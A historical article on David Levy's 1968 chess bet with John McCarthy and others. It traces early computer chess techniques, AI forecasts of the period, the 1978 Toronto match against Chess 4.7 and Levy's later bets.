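# David Levy's 1968 Computer Chess Bet and Early AI Forecasting

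## Computer chess in 1968 and the terms of the bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, bet the American computer scientist John McCarthy £500 that no computer program would beat Levy at chess within ten years. Donald Michie, who led research on artificial intelligence (AI) at Edinburgh University, immediately took on half of McCarthy's stake, and two more researchers later bet against Levy. Levy won the bet in 1978. It was an early case of prominent AI researchers risking their own money on a forecast about their field with a set deadline. Chess suited such a forecast because it has fixed rules and numerical ratings of players' strength.

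### How a program chose a move

Claude Shannon set out the basic design of a chess program in a 1950 paper, and Marsland (1987), in *Searching for Chess*, traces most early programs to it. The program starts from the position on the board and generates the legal moves, then the legal replies to each, and so on, building a tree whose branches are moves. Programmers measure the tree's depth in ply. One ply is a move by one side, so a six-ply search looks three moves ahead for each player. If every position offers W moves, a search of D ply ends in W^D positions. Marsland puts W at about 35 for chess, which gives 1.5 million end positions at four ply and 1.8 billion at six.

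No machine could follow every line of play to checkmate, so a program stopped at some depth and scored the positions it had reached, using a formula called the evaluation function. According to Marsland, material (the number and value of each side's pieces) outweighed everything else in most programs, and smaller terms covered factors such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Paul Stein and Stanislaw Ulam, of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, described a very simple evaluation function in the magazine Computers and Automation (1957). They counted the squares to which a side could legally move, treated a pawn as worth eight such moves, and valued the other pieces in proportion.

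The program chooses a move by working backwards through the tree from these scores. Under the minimax rule, it takes the highest available score on its own turns and assumes the lowest on the opponent's turns. Suppose the program can play A or B. Move A allows two replies, leading to scores of +1 and +3. The opponent will choose the first, so A is worth +1. If the first reply to B leads to −2, then B is worth at most −2. That is already worse than A, so the program can drop B without looking at the other replies.

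That shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. The program keeps two bounds during the search, alpha, which is the score it has already secured, and beta, which is the score to which the opponent can already restrict it. It abandons any line that can no longer change the result, yet finds the same value as a full minimax search. The savings depend on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always tries the best one first, the number of end positions falls from W^D to W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. At six ply, this reduces 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. Marsland, following the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, traces this central technique of computer chess to McCarthy, who bet against Levy, and his group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

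Computers were still too slow to examine every possible sequence more than a few moves ahead. Stein and Ulam followed a standard opening line and found an average of just over 31 legal moves at each turn, which gives roughly 890 million sequences at six ply. A machine that carried out a million elementary operations a second, which they expected within two or three years, would have needed well over two hours per move to examine them all. A programmer could either examine every legal move to a shallow depth (brute-force search) or examine only the moves that looked promising, as human players do (selective search). Selective search allows more depth but may discard the best move without examining it.

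The measure of playing strength is the rating, on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the gaps between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 rating points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. In these terms, Levy and McCarthy disagreed about how quickly the best program would close the gap with Levy himself.

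### Forecasts and programs before the bet

Much bolder forecasts than McCarthy's were already on record. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, addressed the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on behalf of himself and his colleague Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published address, contains four predictions for the next ten years. The first was that a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The others were that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics judged to have real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements.

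The Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post that reprints much of the address, also shows how little evidence Simon had. He conceded that successful programs of this type were "still very few", and he credited the existing chess programs with only the rudiments of the game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who had read about the program behind the prediction and recalled laughing because he "knew too much about chess". The ten years ran out in November 1967, nine months before Levy and McCarthy met, and no program was anywhere near the world title.

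The Los Alamos group were keen on the research but much more careful about dates. Their program ran on MANIAC I, which performed about 10,000 operations a second. To get a move in about ten minutes from a four-ply search, they had to shrink the game to a six-by-six board without bishops. In its three games, the program played itself, lost to Martin Kruskal, a strong player from Princeton who started without his queen, and beat a beginner who had learned the game a week earlier. Stein and Ulam were confident that an improved version would find some celebrated combinations, but they thought it very likely that nobody would program a machine to play master chess "within the next 10 or perhaps even 20 years". The longer period ended in 1977, a year before Levy's deadline, which makes their forecast far better than Simon's from the same autumn.

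*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1983 passage in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that the first AI researchers expected great chess to lead them to "the core of human intellectual behavior". Those researchers believed that all intelligent behaviour rested on a few principles, which they could isolate in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply elsewhere. On that view, a program of master strength would be strong evidence that a general machine was on its way. Muehlhauser also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, a chess program that could beat the Scottish champion by 1978 was one of McCarthy's more modest expectations. The British statistician I. J. Good went further, guessing in 1962 that machines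 would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978.

Muehlhauser wrote his review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much to discount present forecasts because of past over-optimism. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, so the bet falls well inside that period. He also found that later writers exaggerate the hype. For example, they often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

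Others were cautious at the time. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed that the period of human-computer partnership before machines could do so might last ten years or five hundred. Shannon said in 1961 that efficient machines for pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer from any that then existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole approach in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser, who had expected the report to be weak, later judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

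Most early papers in the field gave no timetable. Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write down their views, in which case the surviving predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was. That seems plausible, though the lack of a written prediction is poor evidence of what a researcher believed.

Chess programs had improved since MANIAC. Alan Kotok and other MIT students wrote one in the early 1960s, and McCarthy backed it in a mid-1960s match that it lost to a program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. In 1967 Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, produced Mac Hack VI, which Marsland calls demonstrably better than every earlier program and than most casual players. It ordered and evaluated moves more carefully than its predecessors, and it stored the values of positions to avoid recalculating them.

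Levy had tested only the older of the two American programs. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), which Monroe Newborn recorded in September 2005, Levy recalled playing Kotok's program at a computing conference in Edinburgh a few weeks before the bet and beating it fairly easily. He had also heard that an American program, very likely Greenblatt's, had done badly in a small local tournament. These results were good evidence of how well programs played in 1968 but little evidence of how fast they would improve, which was the subject of the bet.

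### The party in Edinburgh

Levy was then a programming assistant at Glasgow University, where he taught undergraduates to program, and was considering a doctorate in computer chess. Michie had befriended him and invited him to the Machine Intelligence Workshop, a yearly meeting of AI researchers in Edinburgh. At a party during the workshop, McCarthy, by then a professor at Stanford, brought out a chess set, and Levy beat him.

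Levy has described what followed at least twice, in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982) and in the 2005 interview, and the accounts differ slightly. In the book, McCarthy remarked that he "thought" a program would beat Levy within ten years, while in the interview he was "sure" of it. Neither account includes a probability. Levy attributed the remark to the optimism of a man who was in love with his science and did not realise how much there is in chess, and he offered to bet.

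Levy proposed £500, when his salary was £895 a year. He later said that he had chosen the figure arbitrarily and did not expect McCarthy to accept. In the 1982 account, Michie was sitting on the floor a couple of feet away, joined in the argument and agreed to take half the bet. In Levy's 2005 account, Michie was about ten feet away, and McCarthy called across the room to tell him of the offer. Michie immediately asked whether he could have half, which gave McCarthy the enthusiasm to accept. Levy maintained that the bet came about because Michie was so eager to share it.

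### Who bet, and how much

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, joined the bet at another of Michie's workshops, which Levy thought was held the following year. Papert was even more dismissive of Levy's chances than the others and said he would bet on five years rather than ten. Levy replied that five years would be unfair to Papert and offered him the ten-year terms for £250, which Papert accepted. Ed Kozdrowicki, co-author of a chess program called COKO, joined after Levy began attending the American computer chess championships in 1971. Around 1974, Michie phoned Levy to ask whether he could double his share. Levy gave several of these dates from memory, with some hesitation.

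| Opponent | When he bet | Stake | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | August 1968 | £250 | £250 |
| Donald Michie | August 1968 | £250 | £500 |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 | £750 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | 1971 or soon after | £250 | £1,000 |
| Donald Michie | about 1974 | £250 more | £1,250 |

By the end, Levy stood to lose £1,250, about 1.4 times his 1968 salary. This total is easy to confuse with the value of the first £500, which Levy and Newborn give as $1,250 at the time. *The History of Computer Chess, Part 5*, an article on Chess.com, turns the $1,250 into pounds "in today's money".

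When Michie increased his bet, he added a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had developed or helped to develop. He planned to bring this about by working on chess programming himself or leading a team. If someone else's program was the first to beat Levy, Michie would win the main bet but lose the side bet.

All these bets were at even odds, so a bettor with a 50% chance of winning would break even on average. Someone betting only for profit would accept only if he thought his chances were better than that, but how much better cannot be inferred from the stakes. Levy called himself "absolutely certain". He recalled that McCarthy and Kozdrowicki were sure a program would beat him, and that Michie was "very, very confident" when he doubled his stake. In Levy's account, none of them gave a probability.

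### What the terms left open

Levy and McCarthy shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 but never wrote the agreement down. Levy was not sure how much McCarthy knew about the people who joined the bet later, apart from Papert. The bet was only about whether a program could beat Levy, a strong national player in a country he himself described as weak at chess, not whether one could become world champion, as Simon had predicted. Retellings are less precise. According to the Chess.com article, McCarthy predicted a program that could "defeat a master", which any of several hundred players could have tested.

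What would count as a defeat was a more serious question. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* states that Levy bet no program would beat him in a "tournament match", but neither of his own accounts of the party mentions a match, a number of games or a time limit for moves. Whether Levy had to lose a match or just one game could have decided the bet. Ignoring draws, a program rated 200 points below Levy, with an expected score of 0.24 a game, would have about an 81% chance of winning at least one of six games, but only about a 3% chance of winning more than half. The two men also did not settle what would happen if no program challenged him. Under Levy's 2005 wording, he would collect if he remained undefeated, so his opponents needed somebody to build a good enough program and arrange for it to play him.

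Levy could also improve during the bet, which would make him harder for a program to beat. He earned the title of International Master, the rank below grandmaster, in 1969, although the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* describes him as already holding it in 1968. As Scottish champion he went to a world championship qualifying tournament in Portugal, expected to finish near the bottom, and scored the two-thirds of the points needed to earn the International Master title in a single event. McCarthy and Michie had bet against a player with no international title, but he gained one within about a year.

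The terms McCarthy accepted in Edinburgh also didn't specify how the program should play, so a win by any method would have counted. After losing, he told Levy that he had expected an "intelligent" program to beat Levy and was sorry to see that the real progress had come from brute force.

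## How programs and forecasts changed, 1969 to early 1978

In a 1971 paper, Levy argued that progress in computer chess had been slow and that a strong program would need either a conceptual breakthrough or a concerted effort. Without either, he expected play to improve only as computers became faster. He saw this as a reason for doubt, but he underestimated the effect of faster computers, which became one of the main sources of progress.

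Two years later, in 1973, Levy made a much bolder forecast. He speculated that no program would gain the International Master title before the turn of the century, and he added that the idea of an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, a blog post that reprints part of a 1979 interview with Levy in the magazine Omni, quotes both remarks. The bet required programs to stay below his level for five more years, but this forecast covered twenty-seven. Taken literally, it also depended on whether the chess authorities would award titles to programs. As a forecast of playing strength, it was wrong by about a decade, because a program won all four games of a 1989 match against Levy, who was an International Master.

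### Forecasts of human-level AI

A 1972 poll suggests that AI researchers did not expect rapid progress everywhere, despite the bets against Levy. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. In the poll, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computer showed intelligence at the adult human level. Their answers split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Michie cautioned that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development, which left only "samples of subjective opinion".

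Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, argues that these experts were not especially optimistic. Their median answer was 50 years, while the medians in almost all later surveys were 30 to 40. The poll seems to have offered only about five answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50, but even then the group would look no more optimistic than later ones. Grace counts 63 respondents, against only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection she checked. Most of those were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic. This supports Muehlhauser's suspicion that doubters left fewer written predictions, at least for the early 1970s, but it isn't evidence of what researchers believed in 1960.

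McCarthy had bet on a ten-year deadline for chess, but he declined to name any date for human-level AI. In April 1972 he wrote to Michie from Stanford University (1972) that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take. It "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years". The field still had to make some fundamental discoveries, he wrote, and had most likely not even identified the fundamental problems. His reason resembled Levy's point about a conceptual breakthrough, although chess programmers found a way to make progress without one.

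### The turn to brute-force search

David Slate, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen began writing a chess program called Chess at Northwestern University in 1968. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) started a yearly American championship for programs in 1970, and Slate and Atkin (1988), in *Chess 4.5*, list five wins for Chess in the first six events, with second place in 1974. The early versions searched selectively. In 1973 Slate and Atkin wrote a new program, Chess 4.0, rather than modify the old one again, and they switched to brute-force search. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, calls the switch a major turning point and explains it as a way to use the speed of newer computers.

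A brute-force program examined every move to a certain depth, so it could not discard a crucial reply within that depth. It could still misjudge the positions at the end of the search or miss what happened just beyond them. But by the mid-1970s, computers were fast enough for brute-force search to reach a useful depth.

The table shows the best case for alpha-beta search, assuming 35 legal moves at every turn. Chess 4.5 examined up to about 1,500 positions a second on a Control Data Cyber 175, one of the fastest computers of its day. A limit of two hours for forty moves allows an average of three minutes a move, enough time to examine up to about 270,000 positions.

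| Depth | End positions | Time at 1,500 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ply | 44,099 | 29 seconds |
| 6 ply | 85,749 | 57 seconds |
| 7 ply | 1,543,499 | 17 minutes |
| 8 ply | 3,001,249 | 33 minutes |

The computer can finish a six-ply search in three minutes, but not a seven-ply search. Without alpha-beta, six ply would take about two weeks. The spare time at six ply matters because no program orders its moves perfectly, and a practical one must follow captures and checks beyond the nominal depth. Counting intermediate positions, which these figures leave out, raises the six-ply total to about 134,000, still half of what the computer can examine in three minutes.

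Each further ply multiplies the work by an uneven amount, as the table shows, but the average is the square root of 35, or about 5.9. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that Ken Thompson, co-designer of the chess machine Belle, made versions of Belle play each other at different depths and found a steady gain of about 200 rating points per ply. A later experiment found smaller gains beyond seven ply. At 5.9 times the work and 200 points per ply, a program would gain 200 points from a computer about six times as fast and about 260 from one ten times as fast.

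Levy could not have known this in 1971, since Thompson published the result in 1982. Games between versions of one program may also exaggerate the gain against people. Still, the estimate shows how much programs could gain from Levy's third possibility. Chess 4.7, the 1978 version, examined about 3,600 positions a second on a Cyber 176. By Thompson's figure, the increase from 1,500 added roughly 100 points in about two years, with no new idea about chess.

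Better hardware was only part of the reason programs improved. Slate and Atkin's program, like Greenblatt's before it, stored the values of positions it had already searched. Levy told the Computer History Museum in 2005 that the yearly tournaments were the main reason programs steadily improved, because programmers talked during and between games and went home with each other's ideas. Access to computers also improved. In the Omni interview, Levy recalled meeting people in 1972 who were writing a chess program in secret because their university would have accused them of wasting computer time. By 1979 he had changed his mind about speed and predicted that "sheer force of computer power" would wipe out the best human players, though he would have preferred a champion program that examined fewer positions intelligently.

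### Programs against people, 1974 to 1977

Northwestern's championships showed only that its program was better than other programs. As Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, so a forecaster needed results against people, or at least the judgement of a strong player who had watched the programs closely. Levy was a strong player and directed or commented on most of the important computer tournaments. He had £1,250 at stake after Michie raised his share.

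Levy dated his first real surprise at a program's play to the first world computer championship, held in Stockholm in 1974 and won by the Soviet program Kaissa. While commentating on one game, he told the audience that he would be very surprised if an American program gave up a piece for a positional advantage, and the program then did so. Programs normally gave up a piece only when they could calculate a definite return. A human player would have found the move easily, but Levy had thought programs would not make that kind of move. Afflictor quotes him calling it the first really significant jump he had seen.

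On 19 October 1975, at the ACM championship in Minneapolis, Levy played twelve programs at once, winning ten games and drawing two. Monroe Newborn, who organised the event and entered his own program, Ostrich, described the evening in *David vs. 12 Goliaths* (Newborn, 1977). He had expected Levy to finish before midnight. Ostrich had a chance after Levy's weak 25th move but lost on move 50. Chess 4.4 and the University of Waterloo's Treefrog both got ahead of Levy but could not plan how to turn their advantages into wins, and he had to fight until well past midnight to draw those games.

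Levy's score of 11 out of 12 would normally imply a lead of a little over 400 rating points. Since he was dividing his attention among twelve boards while the programs took about three minutes a move, his lead in single games was probably larger. Chess Programming Wiki's *ACM 1975* rates the 1975 programs at 1800 to 2000, which seems high for the field as a whole. Newborn thought Levy's bet might still be safe in a head-to-head match, but ended with a warning to Levy.

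Chess 4.5 then entered human tournaments. In July 1976 it played in the class B section of the Paul Masson championships in California and won all five games against opponents rated 1693 to 1784. Frey, in *CHESS 4.5*, writes that nobody was more surprised than Slate and Atkin, who had always placed the program in class C, one class lower. The same version had played in the 1975 computer championship, but it now ran on a more powerful computer. In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against a stronger field, beating Charles Fenner, who was rated 2016.

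The second victory persuaded both sides that a challenge was worthwhile. Levy later wrote, in a passage quoted by the Computer History Museum, that before 1977 no program had been good enough for a formal match. In March Michie tried to arrange one, and on 1 April Levy played Chess 4.5 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Levy won the first of two planned games in 43 moves. They did not play the second because the program could no longer win the match.

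Tournament ratings overstated the Northwestern program's chances against Levy because he had studied how it played, unlike most of its tournament opponents. He had noticed that in the Sicilian Defence, an opening he knew very well, the program tended to exchange knights in a way that left Black with an isolated pawn. Its evaluation function treated such a pawn as a weakness, but in this opening the weakness hardly matters, and Black gains a majority of pawns in the centre. Levy deliberately played an inferior move to take the program out of its stored openings. It exchanged knights as he expected, and he got the position he wanted. Newborn remembered a match between Levy and Kaissa in Montreal, but Levy had no memory of it in 2005.

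Slate and Atkin improved the program again for the second world computer championship, in Toronto in August 1977. The new version, Chess 4.6, could search for a reply during its opponent's time and gave more weight to king safety. It won all four of its games and then beat Kaissa in an exhibition. Levy, who was commentating again, told a reporter about his bet: "I'd need odds the next time." Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* records the remark but not the odds he wanted or the length of a new bet, so the remark can't be converted into a probability. It suggests that he would no longer offer the even terms of 1968.

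The program was a stronger opponent in fast games. In September 1977 it beat the grandmaster Michael Stean, rated 2485, in a blitz game in London, with Levy moving its pieces. Stean had five minutes for the whole game, and the program averaged seven seconds a move. Frey suggests that brute-force programs were better at speed chess, relative to people, than at tournament chess. A forecaster who relied on the Stean game would therefore have overrated the program's chances in a slow match.

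### Projecting the trend in spring 1978

By the end of April 1978, when Chess 4.6 won all five games at the Twin Cities Open in Minneapolis, its rating was 2040. A forecaster could have drawn a straight line through 2040 and an earlier rating to estimate when programs would reach Levy's 1971 international rating of 2380. Levy estimated the strength of programs in late 1970 at 1750. A line from that estimate rises 290 points in about 7.4 years, or 39 a year, and reaches 2380 around the start of 1987. A line from Chess 4.5's rating of 1722 in July 1976 rises 318 points in under two years, or 180 a year, and reaches 2380 in early 1980.

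These calculations are flawed because they compare the programs' United States Chess Federation ratings with Levy's 2380, which was on a different scale. Levy put American ratings about 150 points higher, which would make his own roughly 2530 on that scale. The table gives dates for both 2380 and 2530 and treats all the starting figures as American ratings.

| Starting figure | Rating | Points a year | Reaches 2380 | Reaches 2530 |
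|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack VI, end of 1968 | 1529 | 55 | 1984 | 1987 |
| Levy's estimate, late 1970 | 1750 | 39 | 1987 | 1991 |
| ChessBase's estimate, 1970 | 1400 | 86 | 1982 | 1984 |
| Chess 4.5's rating, July 1976 | 1722 | 180 | 1980 | 1981 |
| Chess 4.5's performance, July 1976 | 1950 | 51 | 1985 | 1988 |

A good argument for using the short period was that it began after the change to brute force. The longer periods included the early 1970s, which Frey (1983), in *Second Appendix CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*, describes as years of high expectations and relatively little progress. But an error in the starting figure has a larger effect over a short period. If the 1976 rating was 100 points too low, the trend was too steep by 57 points a year, whereas the same error in the 1970 figure changes the trend by about 14 points a year. The short period also included a move to a faster computer,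 and nobody could count on a similar jump every two years.

The starting figures could easily have been wrong by 100 points or more. ChessBase, a chess software company, puts the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400, or 350 points below Levy's estimate. The last two rows of the table, both for 1976, use the same tournament. One gives the program's official rating and the other its performance rating over the five games, all of which it won. Under the Elo formula no finite rating predicts a perfect score, so any performance figure depends on an arbitrary adjustment. One of the program's opponents called it the strongest 1572 player he had ever seen. Frey adds in his second appendix that Slate and Atkin put it at about 1800 in early 1976, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier report that they considered it class C.

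Even the 2040 rating was approximate. The American federation considers a rating provisional if it is based on 25 or fewer games, and Chess 4.7 had played only 31 tournament games before it played Levy in 1978. Regan later used the quality of its moves in that match to estimate its strength at 2120, plus or minus 490 points.

Levy's defeat in December 1989 fits the slower trends better, but it shows only that programs had caught up with him by then. Another program, HiTech, had passed 2400 in 1988. The trend line from Levy's own estimate reaches his level in 1987 or 1991, depending on the scale. It comes close partly by luck, since using ChessBase's figure for the same year moves the date forward by five to seven years.

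The choice of period made little difference to the bet, which had four months left. Even at 180 points a year, Chess would have reached only about 2100 by the end of August. At that rating, its expected score under the Elo formula would have been 0.17 a game against a player rated 2380 and 0.08 against one rated 2530. Based on Thompson's later figure, closing the whole 490-point gap through speed alone would have required a computer nearly 80 times as fast.

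## The 1978 match, the payment and Levy's later contests

Levy's final defence of the bet began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, five days before the deadline. J. R. Douglas, who helped connect the computer to the playing hall, reported on the match in Byte's *Life with Your Computer* (1978). He writes that in late 1977 and early 1978 Levy had won the first game of a short match against each of Chess 4.6, Duke University's Duchess, Greenblatt's program and Kaissa. Kaissa's inclusion supports Newborn's recollection of a match against it over Levy's recollection.

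Levy's opponent in Toronto was Chess 4.7, running on a Cyber 176 in Minnesota and connected by telephone. The match rules set terms that the handshake in Edinburgh had left open. Levy would play six games and needed only three points, so a tie would win him the bet.

The match was unfinished when the bet's deadline passed. Levy and the program had played two games in August, which left Levy ahead 1½–½, and they did not start the third until 2 September. If the program had come back to win, the bettors would have had to decide whether Levy's defeat in September counted.

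### Five games in Toronto

| Game | Levy's colour | Opening | Result for Levy | Score (Levy first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Quiet flank opening | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | Black | Sicilian Defence | Win | 1½–½ |
| 3 | White | English Opening | Win | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Black | Latvian Gambit | Loss | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | White | English Opening | Win | 3½–1½ |

Levy nearly lost the first game. He spent nine and a half minutes on his twelfth move, a small pawn advance, and the program used that time to find a strong knight sacrifice. Levy said afterwards that he would have resigned at once against a human master, but he trusted himself to outplay the program in the endgame. *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* (Harding, 2003) says the program entered the endgame a piece ahead, but the moves in Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* show level pieces and three extra pawns for the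 program, which should still have been a large advantage. Levy won the pawns back or exchanged them until he had a bishop against two pawns, and drew.

In the second game the program exchanged knights on move eight of a Sicilian, a habit Levy had exploited in Pittsburgh a year earlier. It later had to give up its queen for a rook. Levy told the Computer History Museum that in one of his games with White he used the English Opening to play a Sicilian with colours reversed and an extra move, aiming from the start for an endgame that suited him. This description fits game three, in which the players had exchanged queens by move 20 and a pawn one step from promotion decided the game on move 42.

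Levy now needed only a draw from the three remaining games. He chose the Latvian Gambit, a risky opening in which Black offers a pawn on the second move. According to Byte, he had decided on it a few hours earlier while playing Josef Smolij, a local speed-chess expert who taught the gambit in Yonge Street for 50 cents a lesson. The program won a pawn and ended an attack by Levy's rooks by exchanging pieces. On move 48 it found a bishop check that the masters in the hall had missed, including fourteen-year-old Joel Benjamin, who later helped IBM prepare the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Levy resigned after 56 moves. Byte called it the first computer victory over a master at tournament level. Levy said he had only been "experimenting", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Checkmate!' cried the robot*.

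Levy went back to slow, closed play in the fifth game and won in 43 moves, which gave him the match by 3½–1½. The players did not play the sixth game. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, which would require Levy to have won a sixth game.

### What the score implied about strength

The Elo formula can be turned round to estimate a rating lead from a score. If a player scores a fraction E of the points, the implied lead is

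d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)).

Levy scored 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points. He thought his true lead was at least 200, because he could have avoided the loss in game four by taking no risks. On the American scale, the players' published ratings differed by nearly 500 points. A lead that large predicts a score of about 4.7 out of 5 for Levy, so the program did better than its rating predicted.

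Five games are too few to choose between these figures. Without the fourth game, Levy's score is 3.5 out of 4 and his implied lead rises from 147 to 338 points. The standard error of his average score is about 0.2, and one standard error either side gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9, which corresponds to anything from equal strength to a lead of about 380 points. The match also stopped as soon as Levy had won it, which tends to exaggerate a winner's lead. The result is good evidence that Chess 4.7 was not much stronger than Levy, but it can't reliably show how much weaker the program was.

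### A bettor who was also the yardstick

Levy had prepared specifically for playing against programs. He first checked that the program had no short tactical trick, a sequence of perhaps three to seven moves that won material. Then he made moves whose purpose would become clear only beyond the depth of its search. The program judged each position separately, and occasionally it weakened a square or moved a piece away from an area that Levy intended to attack.

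In his 1979 interview with Omni, which Afflictor reprints, Levy described a related weakness called the horizon effect. Suppose a program that searches four moves ahead is about to lose a knight. If giving up a pawn delays the loss to the fifth move, the program evaluates the knight as safe, so it gives up the pawn and then loses the knight anyway.

Levy summed up his style as "do nothing — but do it very well". Michie, who had lost money to this method, later wrote that it scored heavily against programs but did not work against human masters (quoted in Keene's *Computer slayer*, 1989). He added that a stronger player who knew less about computers might be tempted into tactics and lose. He also described an informal trial of whether Levy could teach the method. Dominic Lawson, a former county player of about 2250 strength, played a 30-minute game against Deep Thought after about an hour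 of coaching from Levy. The program had recently beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Lawson ran short of time and lost, but by Michie's account he had put the program in serious danger.

Levy's own results also fit his theory. In February 1979 he played Chess 4.8, the next version of the program, on German television and chose another sharp gambit. Friedel (2017), who helped make the broadcast, reprints the players' notes in *Computer chess history*. In them, Levy calls his position "hopelessly lost" by move 17. He escaped with a draw, partly because of an operator's error. After the telephone line failed, someone restarted the program with a setting that made it treat Levy as 200 points weaker than itself, so it turned down a draw and got into trouble. Across the two events, Levy scored 3½ out of 4 in games he opened quietly and half a point out of 2 in games he opened with a gambit, though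 six games are too few to prove much.

Beating Levy was therefore a harder test than playing at master level. A program might play evenly with masters who had never studied it and still lose to Levy, who had directed the computer tournaments for years and was by then helping Texas Instruments write a chess program. He was entitled to prepare, since the bet was about whether a program could beat him, but anyone who used the result to judge the general strength of programs would have underrated them.

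The test also depended on how hard Levy tried. With the bet almost won, he played an opening he considered unsound. Money was only part of his motive. The Canadian National Exhibition paid him a fee to play, but he later said the publicity had also been very good for his career.

### The payment

McCarthy sent a cheque, and Michie and Papert also paid. Kozdrowicki "welched on the bet", in Levy's words. The only evidence that he defaulted is Levy's account, given 27 years later. If the other three paid their full stakes, Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250 he was owed. He depended on his opponents' good faith because there was no written agreement and no money had been set aside. Michie's side bet, that any program to beat Levy would be one Michie had worked on, never took effect.

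British retail prices roughly tripled between 1968 and 1978, so the original £500 bought about what £170 had bought when Levy and McCarthy made the bet. The stake had fallen in value from nearly seven months of Levy's 1968 salary to a little over two. Inflation did not change the odds, because either side would have paid in the same devalued pounds, and the break-even probability stayed at 50%. But it gave both sides less reason to care about the result than the bet's terms suggested. Linking the stake to prices or wages would have avoided this.

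McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter that is known only from Levy's description. In it he regretted the success of brute force and added that he did not mind losing on those terms. His regret was probably sincere, but his forecast would still have been wrong if the bet had been restricted to intelligent programs. The programs that searched selectively, in a more human way, had done worse than Chess 4.7, so Levy would have won that bet even more easily.

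The letter shows that McCarthy cared about how a machine would come to play well, while the bet covered only whether it would win. If Chess 4.7 had won the match, McCarthy would have won the money through a kind of progress he found disappointing. The bet did not properly test Levy's reasons either. He had doubted that programs would improve much without new ideas, and they improved a great deal through speed, though not quickly enough to beat him by 1978.

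A limit on search could have made the bet a more direct test of the disagreement. Levy told Omni that the best programs might examine two million positions before a move, while a master looked at perhaps fifty. The two men could have required the program to win while examining no more than, say, a thousand positions before each move. In 1968 neither seems to have thought that how many positions the program examined would matter.

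### New forecasts and a new bet

The match changed Levy's mind about the long-term prospects of computer chess. When Omni asked him about I. J. Good's suggestion that a computer could become world champion, he replied that he would have called it nonsense ten years earlier, but now he was "absolutely sure" that it would happen "in due course". He gave no date for the championship, but he expected computers to become perhaps a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade.

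Levy had the mechanism right, but that figure was far too high for chess. Chess 4.7 examined about 3,600 positions a second, and Michie credited the top machines of 1989 with over 700,000. This increase of nearly 200 times was enough for programs to overtake Levy. Thompson's experiments gave a rule of thumb of 200 rating points for each sixfold gain in speed, which would add almost 600 points to a program rated about 2040. Deep Thought reached an American rating above 2500 in 1988.

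Levy was still willing to bet on the short run. Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming books whom the Chess Programming Wiki lists as president of the ACM in 1978, suggested to Levy that he wouldn't make another bet like that now. Levy answered that he was good for another five years, and in 1979 they bet $1,000 on it. Levy's account mentions no odds in his favour, although he had told a reporter in 1977 that he would need them next time.

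Levy settled this bet in 1984 by playing Cray Blitz, which had won the world computer championship the year before. He had given up competitive chess in 1978, so he trained seriously with another International Master, Danny Kopec, and they developed the do-nothing strategy further. Levy remembered winning 4–0, possibly with one game forfeited because of a hardware fault. The program "never stood a chance", which is another sign of how much his preparation helped.

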